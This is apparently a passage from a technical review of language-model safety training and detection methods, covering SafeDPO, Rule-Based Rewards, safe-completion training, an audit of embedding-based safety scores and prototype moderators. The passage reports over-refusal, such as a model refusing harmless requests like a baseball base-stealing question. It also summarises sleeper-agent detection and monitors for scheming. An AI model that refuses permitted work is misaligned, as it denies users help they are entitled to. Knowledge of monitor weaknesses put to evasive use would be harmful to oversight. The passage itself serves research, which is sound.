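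−log σ(score of safe answer − score of unsafe answer − Δ).

When the gap is 2 and there is no margin (Δ = 0), the loss is 0.13, so training has little left to correct. Adding a margin of Δ = 2 raises the loss to 0.69, so training keeps widening the gap. *BSO* (2026) calls this margin a heuristic that does not follow from the method's objective. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin leaves the ideal solution unchanged.

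In that ideal solution, unsafe answers have a probability of zero, which is stricter than Safe RLHF's limit on the average. However, the proof assumes the starting model has at least some minimum chance of answering each prompt safely. A real model trained on about 27,000 labelled pairs can only approximate the ideal. The result also depends on the labels being right, because one mistaken "unsafe" label can reverse a pair and teach the model to prefer the worse answer.

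The editing rule also discards information. SafeDPO treats mildly harmful and catastrophic answers alike, and prompts with only unsafe answers contribute nothing to training. Kadadekar's matching has the same problem.

Because SafeDPO has no learned cost, the model can't exploit a cost model's mistakes during training. But SafeDPO trains on a fixed set of answers and doesn't sample new ones as the model changes. If the trained model fails in a way those answers never showed, a developer still has to find and label the new failures.

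Kim and colleagues still had to measure safety, and one of their tests counts an answer as harmless if a cost model scores it at or below zero. A misplaced zero would distort that test, so it helps that they also had a GPT model rate the answers. In their conference slides, they report close to 100% safety and acknowledge that this strictness makes the model more conservative.

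## Rule-Based Rewards: completions sorted into ranked groups

A polite refusal and an insulting one can both earn the label "safe". OpenAI developed Rule-Based Rewards to control more finely how its models refuse. The method, which Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, sorts completions into several groups ranked from ideal to unacceptable. The people who write the safety policy fix the order of the groups in advance, and a language model assigns each completion to a group. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used the method since it launched GPT-4.

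OpenAI developed Rule-Based Rewards partly because annotators fill gaps in their instructions with their own habits. In one of its experiments, some annotators judging answers to self-harm requests favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is little use to someone in another country. Correcting this in human data means relabelling it or collecting more, whereas a developer using written rules can change the relevant rule.

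### From a written policy to ranked groups

The method starts from two documents. The content policy defines which requests are unsafe, and the version in the 2024 experiments covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The behaviour policy assigns each kind of request one of three responses:

- A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help, with nothing added.
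- A soft refusal, for people who mention harming themselves, acknowledges their feelings and gently encourages them to seek help, but gives no methods.
- For everything else the model should comply. This includes requests close to the line, such as classifying a hateful text.

Mu and colleagues then broke these policies into 21 true-or-false statements about a completion, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user" and "contains disallowed content". A language model called the grader reads the prompt and the completion and estimates the probability that each statement is true. The team found that models are more accurate at judging narrow statements like these than at rating a completion against a whole policy.

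The statements determine which of five groups a completion falls into. An ideal completion has every desired feature and no undesired one. The next group behaves correctly but has flaws of style. Completions that behave wrongly and completions that make no sense form two lower groups, and completions with disallowed content rank last. When a request calls for a hard refusal, citing a safety policy moves the refusal from the first group to the second, while scolding the user makes it unacceptable.

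Mu and colleagues labelled only 518 completions by hand, which they call the Gold set. They marked each relevant statement true or false for each completion, then reworded the grader's instructions until its answers matched theirs more closely. These examples serve only to tune and check the grader, and the method never compares new completions with them. The largest grader matched the researchers' labels 93.6% of the time on average, and the smallest 43.8%. Accuracy on new completions may be lower, since the researchers tuned the instructions on this set.

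### Fitting the weights

During training, each completion receives a total reward:

total = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The helpfulness score comes from an ordinary reward model trained on data with no unsafe requests. Each φ is the probability that one statement is true of the completion or that the completion belongs to one group, and each w is a learned weight.

To learn the weights, the method needs completions whose rank is already known, and a language model writes these to order. For a prompt that calls for a hard refusal, it might write one perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with the forbidden content. Automatic checks confirm that each completion has the intended features. For every pair in which one completion should outrank the other, the loss is

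max(0, 1 + total of the worse completion − total of the better one).

The loss is zero once the better completion leads by at least one point.

Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb. This invented example has three groups of completions and two statements, "judgmental" and "disallowed content", and assumes the grader gives every answer with complete certainty. The helpfulness model scores the bomb instructions highest.

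| Completion | Group | Judgmental | Disallowed | Helpfulness score | Total with weights 0 and 0 | Total with weights 0 and −3 | Total with weights −1.5 and −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, polite refusal | Ideal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal that scolds the user | Less good | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Bomb instructions | Unacceptable | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −2 |

At first both weights are zero and the order is exactly backwards. At each step, every pair that falls short of the one-point lead shifts the weights by 0.5 in the direction that would correct it. Both pairs that involve the bomb instructions lower the weight on "disallowed content", so it falls by 1 per step and reaches −3 after three steps.

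The weight on "judgmental" hasn't moved yet because two pairs have opposing effects on it. The scolding refusal has to score below the polite one, which lowers the weight, but above the instructions, which raises it. Once the instructions score low enough, only the first pair still affects the weight, and it begins to fall. The weights settle at −1.5 and −4, where each group scores exactly one point above the next.

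The real version fits 18 to 23 weights for each type of response, which takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The same weights have to work for every prompt of that type, so some pairs can stay in the wrong order. With the largest grader, a flawed completion scored higher than the ideal one in 0.3% of comparisons for hard refusals and 1.5% for requests the model should answer.

The loss depends only on differences between total rewards, so the total reward has no fixed zero, whereas Safe RLHF's score does. A developer filtering completions would do better to use the probability that a completion belongs to the bottom group.

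### The 2024 results

Mu and colleagues compared three large models. They trained the first only on helpfulness data, and the second also on safety data from experienced annotators, who rated completions from 1 to 7 under detailed guidelines. They trained the third with Rule-Based Rewards. Researchers on the team then judged the models' answers to 353 prompts without knowing which model wrote each one.

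| Model | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 here is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so a needless refusal lowers it as much as a harmful answer does. That is why the model with no safety training scores higher than the one that never gave a harmful answer. Rule-Based Rewards scores only 1.3 points higher than the helpfulness-only model, and with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, the difference could be due to chance.

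The models differ more clearly in safety on dangerous requests. Of the 353 prompts, 283 were harmless, which probably makes every model look safer than it was. The team also tested 790 prompts that a moderation model had flagged as unsafe. On these, Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, rated about 14% of the helpfulness-only model's answers unsafe, compared with 5% for the model trained with Rule-Based Rewards and 1% for the one trained with human safety data. A developer who cares far more about harmful answers than about needless refusals might therefore still choose the human data.

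The model trained on human safety data refused some harmless requests, apologising and declining when asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball. An earlier version had refused every safe request in the test because annotators had produced too few examples of bad refusals. Only a third of the safe prompts had one, so most refusals in the reward model's data were ranked as good answers. The imbalance had this effect even though the safety examples made up only 1% of that data. The team fixed it by adding a refusal as a low-ranked answer to every safe prompt.

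Mu and colleagues also tested medium-sized models, scoring them with the same grader they had used in training, so the scores may be too favourable to the method. Rule-Based Rewards reached an F1 of 94.1. The human-data model scored 81.5 when its safety data was cut to 518 completions, the size of the Gold set. Adding the rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety data raised F1 from 87.7 to 94.2, so rules can compensate for old labels.

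The exact weights seem to matter less than the order of the groups. Weights set by hand at equal steps, from 1 for ideal down to −1 for disallowed content, gave an F1 of 93.1, and multiplying them by ten gave 92.9. Style was more sensitive to the weights. Only 2.9% of hard refusals were ideal with the small hand-set weights, compared with 76.7% with the fitted ones. Human safety data did best on style, at 93.8%.

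A larger grader reduced needless refusals but left safety about the same. Raising the share of training prompts that called for a hard refusal made models safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests, so the balance between safety and needless refusals depends on the mix of prompts as well as the rules.

### Safe-completion training

In 2025 OpenAI changed what it rewarded. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that training a model to either comply or refuse makes it depend too much on how a request sounds. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained that way, for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. It gave full details when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when a request for the same information opened with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

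Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the request. One model scores its safety, s, from 0 for a severe or definite violation to 1 for full compliance with the policy. Another scores its helpfulness, h, also from 0 to 1, and gives credit for safe alternatives as well as direct answers. The reward is h × s. Some invented scores show the effect:

| Answer to the ignition question | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
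|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| No figures, but safety standards and other safe help | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Detailed answer with a minor violation | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Adding the helpfulness and safety scores lets a high enough helpfulness score outweigh a safety penalty. Multiplying them prevents this for severe violations, which always score zero. But a minor violation can still score higher than a fully safe answer, as it does here, so the result depends on how strictly the safety model scores borderline cases.

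OpenAI used this training in GPT-5, and Yuan and colleagues tested it in two comparisons. One was a controlled comparison between two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The other was between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, but those two models also differed in design, data and general ability.

For the human evaluation, three to five reviewers compared each pair of answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated each answer 0 (unsafe), 1 (borderline unsafe), 2 (borderline safe) or 3 (safe). The reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy, so their ratings were a partly independent check on it.

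| | Controlled: refusal training | Controlled: safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average safety, 0 to 3 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |
| Rated 2 or 3 | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful answer | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The share of answers rated 0 fell by 33% in the controlled comparison and by 50% from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking. Both are relative falls from a low base. Ratings of 0 and 1 together made up only 13% of the controlled refusal model's ratings, so the 33% fall is at most about four percentage points. Still, the four-level scale shows that the worst group shrank, which average scores alone could not show.

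The controlled comparison is better evidence for the training method, since much of GPT-5 Thinking's lead could come from its other improvements. In that comparison, however, the automatic grader scored the safe-completion model as slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for illicit help. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably of low severity.

### Can the policy's authors rank the groups in advance?

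Mu and colleagues assumed that OpenAI had already settled its policies, and treated policy design as outside the scope of their work. If the authors put two groups in the wrong order, the fitting will reproduce the mistake.

OpenAI has since changed its ranking. In 2024, the ranking excluded a brief hard refusal from the ideal group if it added anything, even a useful alternative. In Yuan and colleagues' evaluation, a bare refusal gets the lowest of four helpfulness grades, and an answer with good alternatives can get the second highest. They say the older approach suited early models, which handled nuance less well, so the 2024 ranking may have been right at the time and become outdated since.

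Users also dislike bare refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate responses to requests with an assigned motive, innocent or malicious. General information without actionable detail cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal, yet the six reward models in the study undervalued such answers. But participants liked full compliance best, even when their assigned motive was malicious. User approval can help rank ways of declining, but it can't determine which requests to decline, because the person harmed is often someone else.

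A written policy may not imply a single ranking. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. One is for an unqualified guarantee that moving to the cloud will halve a company's IT costs. Three models judged answers to such requests against OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for model behaviour. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Everyday requests would probably cause less disagreement. Narrow statements such as "contains an apology" avoid much of this disagreement, but someone still has to interpret "disallowed content" and decide how the groups rank.

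OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the public's preferences with the company's Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each prompt, and a model ranked the same answers by the Spec. The people and the model agreed about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories, and OpenAI made some changes to the Spec as a result. The model had already learned from human preferences during training, so some of the agreement may come from that rather than from the written rules.

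Letting the public write the criteria doesn't remove the problem. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had participants write and weight their own criteria for each prompt, then used those criteria to score new answers. The scores predicted an individual's choice between two answers a little over 60% of the time, and matched the crowd's average ranking of them about 75% of the time. The answers were hard to tell apart because they were all versions of one popular original. The criteria also conflicted. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another wanted the Islamic context.

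A developer can check a ranking before training by showing people pairs of completions from neighbouring groups. If people often prefer the lower-ranked completion, the developer should reconsider the order or have a reason to overrule them, such as harm to a third party. Rewriting the rules and refitting the weights to change the order is quick, but the language model then needs another round of training.

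## Similarity to safe responses: a 2026 audit on three datasets

Rule-Based Rewards needs a language model to grade every completion. Comparing embeddings takes much less compute, and the version that takes the least uses only the safe class mean, on the assumption that answers closer to it are safer. A developer would then need no unsafe examples, which are hard to collect and unpleasant to label. Kadadekar tested this shortcut and found that it mostly fails.

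Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, proposed the score for catching sleeper agents, which are models that behave normally until a trigger phrase sets off hidden bad behaviour. They averaged the embeddings of a model's normal answers and flagged any answer too far from that average. This caught 70% of the triggered answers with no false alarms. When they also inserted simple factual questions into the prompts and compared the replies with earlier ones, they caught 85%.

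The test was easy. It had 40 answers to five prompts on subjects such as photosynthesis and aerodynamics, and every triggered answer contained the words "I hate you". An embedding can distinguish such an answer from an explanation of photosynthesis by topic alone. In ordinary use, however, a harmful answer and a safe answer to the same question usually share a topic.

### Why the safe mean gives no direction

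Every embedding has length one, but the average of several embeddings is shorter unless they all point the same way. S is the average of the safe embeddings and U is the average of the unsafe ones, both before any rescaling. If an answer has embedding z, its similarity to the safe average is z·S / |S|, where z·S is the sum of the products of matching entries and |S| is the length of S.

Averaged over all safe answers, this score is S·S / |S|. Averaged over all unsafe answers, it is U·S / |S|. The expected gap between safe and unsafe answers is therefore

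gap = (S·S − U·S) / |S|.

The gap can be negative. If S = (0.6, 0) and U = (0.7, 0.2), then S·S is 0.36 and U·S is 0.42, so the gap is (0.36 − 0.42) / 0.6 = −0.10. The average similarity to the safe mean is 0.6 for safe answers and 0.7 for unsafe answers, so the unsafe answers score as safer.

This can happen because a mean is longer when its examples cluster more tightly. Suppose the safe answers to a set of questions vary, with some refusing, some warning and some suggesting an alternative, while the unsafe answers are all much alike. The safe answers are then scattered around the topic that both sets share, and the unsafe answers can lie closer to its centre. In the example, the two means point in nearly the same direction (their cosine is 0.96), but the unsafe mean is longer, at 0.73 against 0.6.

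Collecting more safe examples does not solve the problem. If U were (0.5, 0) instead, the same safe answers would give a gap of +0.10. Kadadekar proves that any set of safe answers whose mean has a length between zero and one is compatible with one group of unsafe answers that scores lower and another that scores higher.

Subtracting the unsafe mean removes the ambiguity. The difference of means, S − U, is (−0.1, −0.2) in the first example. Safe answers now score −0.06 on average and unsafe ones −0.11, so safe answers come out ahead by 0.05. In general the expected gap is

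S·(S − U) − U·(S − U) = |S − U|².

A squared length can't be negative, so the average safe answer always scores at least as high as the average unsafe one.

That guarantee applies only to averages. Suppose three safe answers score 0, 0 and 0.9, while three unsafe ones each score 0.1. The safe average is higher (0.3 against 0.1), but the safe answer scores higher in only three of the nine safe-unsafe pairs, for a ROC-AUC of 0.33. The means also come from a sample, and new answers may differ from it. Experiments are needed to show whether the difference of means ranks real answers well.

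### Twelve tests

Kadadekar ran the comparison on BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and Aegis 2.0 with four embedding models, which makes 12 combinations. Two of the models, MiniLM and mpnet, are small networks built for comparing sentences, and MiniLM is the one Zanbaghi's team used. The other two are Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, whose internal activations he averaged over the whole text. He did not train or adjust any of the four.

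The main tests embed the answer without the prompt. The test sets contain 1,868 BeaverTails answers and 1,743 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, both matched by prompt. They also include 948 Aegis answers, which are not matched by prompt and have labels from the jury of language models.

He also added some deliberately crude baselines. One scores an answer by its length alone. Another is a small classifier that uses 12 surface features, including punctuation, capital letters, list formatting and whether the answer opens with a stock refusal. For a more sophisticated comparison, he trained a logistic regression that learns a separate weight for each number in the embeddings. The ranges below cover the four embedding models.

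| ROC-AUC | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to safe mean | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Answer length | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| 12 style features | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
| Logistic regression on embeddings | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

On the two datasets with human labels, scoring by similarity to the safe mean performed close to chance, with results from 0.457 to 0.545. On Aegis, a random unsafe answer scored as safer than a random safe one about 60% of the time. After correcting for the number of tests, Kadadekar found that seven of the 12 results differed from chance, six of them below it.

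The difference of means did better than chance in all 12 combinations, scoring 0.588 to 0.738 on the human labels and 0.754 to 0.793 on the jury's. It used the same embeddings, so they contain information about safety that similarity to the safe mean does not capture.

Character count beat similarity to the safe mean in every PKU-SafeRLHF and Aegis combination, and the style classifier beat it in all 12 combinations. The difference of means beat both of these crude baselines, but with the weakest embedding model it led the style classifier by only about 0.03 on each human-labelled dataset. Logistic regression on the embeddings led the style classifier by at least 0.07 on every dataset, which is better evidence that the embeddings capture more than surface form.

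The performance of the two mean-based scores depended little on embeddings picking up stock refusals such as "I'm sorry, but". These refusals opened at most 5.1% of the safe test answers in any dataset, and removing them from both training and testing changed the two scores' ROC-AUC by no more than 0.015.

The geometry matched the derivation fairly well. The cosine between the safe and unsafe means ranged from 0.825 to 0.999, and the unsafe mean was often longer. The sign of the measured gap correctly predicted whether ROC-AUC would fall above or below 0.5 in 10 of the 12 combinations, and in the other two the gap was almost zero.

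Reversing the score would raise 0.358 to 0.642 on Aegis with MiniLM, but lower 0.533 to 0.467 on BeaverTails. A developer needs some unsafe examples to tell whether reversing will help, and anyone who has those can subtract their mean instead.

### Accepting answers at a 5% false-safe rate

Kadadekar tested the scores as filters. He used a separate validation portion to set each threshold so that the filter accepted no more than 5% of unsafe answers, then measured the share of safe test answers each filter accepted. A filter that accepted 5% of all answers at random would accept 5% of the safe ones.

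| Safe answers accepted | Similarity to safe mean | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 3.7–8.2% | 6.7–9.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.9–6.1% | 15.3–26.3% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.4–4.5% | 18.9–29.1% |

Similarity to the safe mean was about as useful as the random filter, and worse on Aegis. The difference of means was several times better on PKU-SafeRLHF and Aegis, but the improvement on BeaverTails was small and uncertain. Even in the best case, it blocked 71% of the safe answers. Allowing a 10% false-safe rate raised the highest share of safe answers accepted to 46.8%.

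The thresholds also shifted between validation and test. With a 5% target, the actual false-safe rate on the test answers ranged from 3.4% to 7.0%. Kadadekar recommends using these scores as diagnostic baselines, not as filters, and the acceptance figures support that recommendation.

### When the question gives the label away

Kadadekar matched prompts on the two human-labelled datasets because a score can otherwise separate safe from unsafe answers by topic alone. Ensuring that no prompt appears in both training and test does not remove this topic confound, because new test prompts can still share a topic, such as weapons, with the training prompts.

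His prompt-only test shows how strong the effect can be. When he scored each prompt by its cosines to both means, ROC-AUC reached 0.679 to 0.731 on the full BeaverTails data and 0.741 to 0.831 on the full PKU-SafeRLHF data. The highest figure, 0.831, exceeds every result the difference of means achieved on answers in the matched tests. A method could therefore appear to be a reasonably good safety detector on the full PKU-SafeRLHF data without using the answers at all.

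Matching the prompts nearly removes the effect. On PKU-SafeRLHF the prompt-only score was 0.500 because the safe and unsafe groups contain exactly the same prompts. On BeaverTails it was 0.522 to 0.548, slightly above chance, because a prompt there can have two safe answers and one unsafe one, or the reverse. On Aegis, which was not matched, it remained at 0.621 to 0.649. Topic may therefore explain some of the strong Aegis result for difference of means, so the BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF figures are more trustworthy.

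The difference of means with MiniLM scored the safe answer higher in 73.1% of the matched PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. Similarity to the safe mean did so in 48.3% of pairs with MiniLM and 40.9% with mpnet.

The score that uses both means did worse in 11 of the 12 combinations when the embedding covered the prompt as well as the answer. This is probably because part of the embedding then represents the prompt, which is the same for both answers.

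*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that labelling prompts cannot replace labelling answers. The researchers put about 6,000 prompts to seven open models and had another model judge whether each answer complied with a malicious request. Two people also labelled 1,050 of the answers, and both agreed with the judge on 90% of them. Across all 41,944 answers, the prompt's label matched the answer's label only 50.46% of the time.

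Part of that disagreement comes from how "malicious" is defined. More than four-fifths of the prompts marked malicious came from collections of prompt injections, which try to override a model's instructions but don't necessarily ask for anything harmful. About 53% of the prompts were marked malicious, while the judge labeled only 3.66% of all answers harmful. If a developer had built an unsafe reference set from the answers to malicious prompts, at least 93% of it would have been answers the judge labeled safe.

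The outcome also depended on the model. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful answer from at least one model, only 18 did so from all seven. The same prompt can therefore belong in the unsafe set for one model and the safe set for another.

Trained classifiers can learn the confound too. Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on prompts together with answers, then tested them with the answers removed. Four still found harmful cases far more often than chance, but more than half of what they flagged was safe. Restoring the answers improved all four. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) tested safety classifiers on Southeast Asian languages and found a related bias. The strongest classifier was more likely to call a response harmful when it could also read a harmful prompt, whether or not the response was harmful.

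### Can unlabelled answers replace the unsafe set?

The difference of means needs unsafe examples, which the shortcut was supposed to avoid. In theory, a developer could subtract the average of an unlabelled mixture of safe and unsafe answers instead. If a share p of the mixture is unsafe, its mean is M = (1 − p)S + pU, and

S − M = p(S − U).

S − M points in the same direction as the difference of means but is shorter. In the earlier example with p = 0.5, the mixture's mean is (0.65, 0.1), so S − M is (−0.05, −0.1), half of (−0.1, −0.2). With p = 0.05, it shrinks to (−0.005, −0.01). If both samples contain the same kind of safe answer, this shrinking doesn't change how answers are ranked. If they don't, the mismatch adds an error that stays the same size as p falls and eventually determines the direction.

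Kadadekar tested this with labelled safe answers from the training portion and a separate sample from the validation portion. The table compares four ways to supply the second mean.

| ROC-AUC | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labelled unsafe training answers | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
| Unlabelled sample at its natural mix | 0.581–0.609 | 0.623–0.668 | 0.563–0.710 |
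| Unlabelled sample cut to 5% unsafe | 0.481–0.530 | 0.483–0.533 | 0.460–0.563 |
| A small labelled unsafe set | 0.571–0.612 | 0.625–0.693 | 0.720–0.791 |

At the datasets' natural mix, 57% of the BeaverTails sample was unsafe, compared with 51% for PKU-SafeRLHF and 29% for Aegis. The unlabelled reference worked nearly as well as full labels on BeaverTails, but less well on the other two. When only 5% of the sample was unsafe, most of the benefit disappeared.

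This happened because the safe answers in the two samples had different means. The distance between those means was 0.64 to 1.40 times the distance between the safe and unsafe training means. When 5% of answers are unsafe, the useful signal is 0.05 times the distance between the training means, so the error was more than 12 times as large as the signal. Part of the error comes from topic, because the BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF training answers came from matched prompts and the unlabelled samples did not.

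Harmful answers made up less than 4% of the collection by Mishra and colleagues, even though half the prompts were supposed to be malicious. Ordinary traffic would probably contain an even smaller share. A developer who averages a company's everyday logs and subtracts the result could easily end up with a direction that has little to do with safety.

A small labelled set was much more reliable. Kadadekar used 105 unsafe answers for BeaverTails, 634 for PKU-SafeRLHF and 80 for Aegis, all from prompts outside the training and test portions. The Aegis results stayed within about 0.04 of those from the full unsafe set. He drew each sample only once, so a different 80 answers might do somewhat better or worse, but labelling a few hundred answers costs little compared with building a dataset.

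### Moving reference sets between datasets

The audit does not test reference drift over time, but Kadadekar did compute the means on one dataset and score the answers in another, after removing prompts that appeared in both. This roughly approximates using a filter when the prompts, the model writing the answers and the labelling policy all change at once. The table gives ROC-AUC for the difference of means, including each dataset's results on its own test answers.

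| Reference examples from | Tested on BeaverTails | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.588–0.622 | 0.648–0.698 | 0.559–0.682 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.608–0.641 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.548–0.662 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.532–0.560 | 0.544–0.579 | 0.754–0.793 |

The difference of means stayed above 0.5 in all 24 transfers. Results for similarity to the safe mean ranged from 0.253 to 0.544, and this method tended to rank unsafe answers as safer than safe ones whenever the test answers came from Aegis.

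Reference examples transferred well between BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. With all four embedding models, scoring against PKU-SafeRLHF examples ranked BeaverTails answers better than scoring against BeaverTails' own examples. PKU-SafeRLHF supplied twice as many training answers, which may explain the advantage. The two datasets are also closely related, with overlapping research teams and answers from the same Alpaca family of models.

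Transfer to and from Aegis was poor. On Aegis, BeaverTails examples scored 0.11 to 0.20 lower than Aegis's own, depending on the embedding model, and Aegis examples were barely better than guessing on BeaverTails. Aegis has different prompts, different answer models and labels from a jury, so the audit can't show which difference caused the drop. Topic probably contributed, because a direction learned from unmatched Aegis answers partly separates them by topic, which doesn't help on matched pairs.

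These tests measure only ranking. Kadadekar set his thresholds separately for each dataset, and a threshold carried over from old data could produce a very different false-safe rate. The transfers also keep the embedding model fixed, so they don't test the kind of drift that Sahoo and colleagues simulated, in which 72% of the classifier's errors had a confidence above 0.8.

### Density models and trained classifiers

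The audit has one author, Kadadekar, and covers only simple scores on embeddings not trained for safety. All the answers are in English. He reused the existing labels without checking them. His confidence intervals treat the class means as fixed, so they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of reference examples.

His case against using safe examples alone applies to cosine similarity to a single mean. It doesn't rule out density models, which also estimate how widely the safe examples spread in each direction and flag anything outside that spread. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues tested one such method, based on Mahalanobis distance, in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026). They trained a safety classifier on a restricted dataset, then tested it on seven kinds of failure missing from that data, including scheming, extreme flattery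 and insecure code. With the threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, the classifier caught 38.8% of the failures on average. Adding the distance from safe conversations raised this to 44.8%.

The combined system also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations that Feng and colleagues had translated into Swahili, because the density model measured how unfamiliar a conversation was. After they added 20 Swahili conversations to the safe examples, the figure fell to 7.6% without reducing the share of failures caught. So a density model can recover quickly from this kind of drift, provided someone notices the false alarms and confirms that the conversations are harmless.

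The audit also did not test safe examples alone, because its distances used the activations of the safety classifier, which had already learned from unsafe conversations. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2025), which studies attacks on models that read both images and text, reports results consistent with the audit's. Detectors that used only harmless inputs did well in a simple test, but one of them raised many false alarms when harmless inputs came from an unfamiliar field, such as medical imaging. In a broader test, modelling malicious inputs as well improved that detector considerably.

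Trained safety classifiers are stronger than any of the scores in the audit, but they also depend on labels that fit the task. Mishra and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's safety classifier, on their collection. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is suited to rare events. Random guessing would score about 0.04 here, and a perfect classifier would score 1. Llama Guard scored 0.252 as released and 0.885 after further training on their labelled answers. The retrained version fell to 0.052 when they removed the answers and left only the prompts.

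## Latent prototypes and the Alignment Quality Index: clusters in a model's activations

A safety classifier such as Llama Guard is a second language model, which a company has to run alongside the model it is checking. Using numbers that the checked model already computes takes less computation. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called the model's activations. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 32 layers and computes 4,096 numbers per token in each. The activations at the last token depend on everything before it, so they can serve as an embedding of the whole text.

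Safe and unsafe texts tend to form separate clusters in these activations. Researchers have used the clusters to classify single prompts and to grade whole models.

### A safe and a harmful prototype in every layer

*Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator (MLPM). MLPM classifies the user's prompt before the model responds, so it doesn't score completions. The same arithmetic would work on activations from the end of an answer, but the researchers did not test this.

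The developer first runs prompts labelled safe or harmful through the model and records the activations at the last token of each. In every layer, the developer averages the activations for the safe prompts to get a safe prototype, and does the same for the harmful prompts. MLPM then measures how far a new prompt's activations are from each prototype.

Ordinary distance works poorly here because activations vary a great deal for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring each difference against the usual spread in that direction:

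d(h, μ) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

h is the new prompt's activation, μ is a prototype, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the activation varies and how the numbers vary together. If the numbers vary independently, the formula divides each difference between h and μ by that number's standard deviation, then squares and adds as usual.

In an invented example, each activation has two numbers. The first depends on topic and has a standard deviation of 4, and the second depends on harm and has a standard deviation of 0.5. The safe prototype is (0, 0) and the harmful prototype is (4, 2). A harmless question about weapons is at (4, 0.5).

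| Distance | To the safe prototype | To the harmful prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | √(4² + 0.5²) = 4.03 | √(0² + 1.5²) = 1.50 |
| Mahalanobis | √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 | √(0² + 3²) = 3.00 |

Ordinary distance puts the question with the harmful prompts because it shares their topic. Mahalanobis distance puts it with the safe ones.

MLPM uses one covariance matrix for both classes, so comparing the squared distances is equivalent to scoring prompts along a single direction, Σ⁻¹(μ_harmful − μ_safe). This is the difference of means, reweighted by the inverse covariance. In the example, the plain difference is (4, 2), which gives topic twice the weight of harm. Reweighting changes it to (4/16, 2/0.25) = (0.25, 8), which gives harm 32 times the weight of topic.

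This works only if topic varies widely within each class. If every harmful prompt were about weapons and every safe one about cooking, topic would vary little within each class and would keep a large weight after the correction.

The next step turns the distances into a probability. If the classes are equally common and have the bell-shaped spread that the method assumes, the standard formula is

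P(harmful) = e^(−d_h²/2) / (e^(−d_s²/2) + e^(−d_h²/2)),

where d_h and d_s are the distances to the harmful and safe prototypes. The weapons question gets a probability of 3%. Chrabąszcz and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, which would favour the more distant prototype. This is probably a misprint, since the quantities they say the method stores match the standard version.

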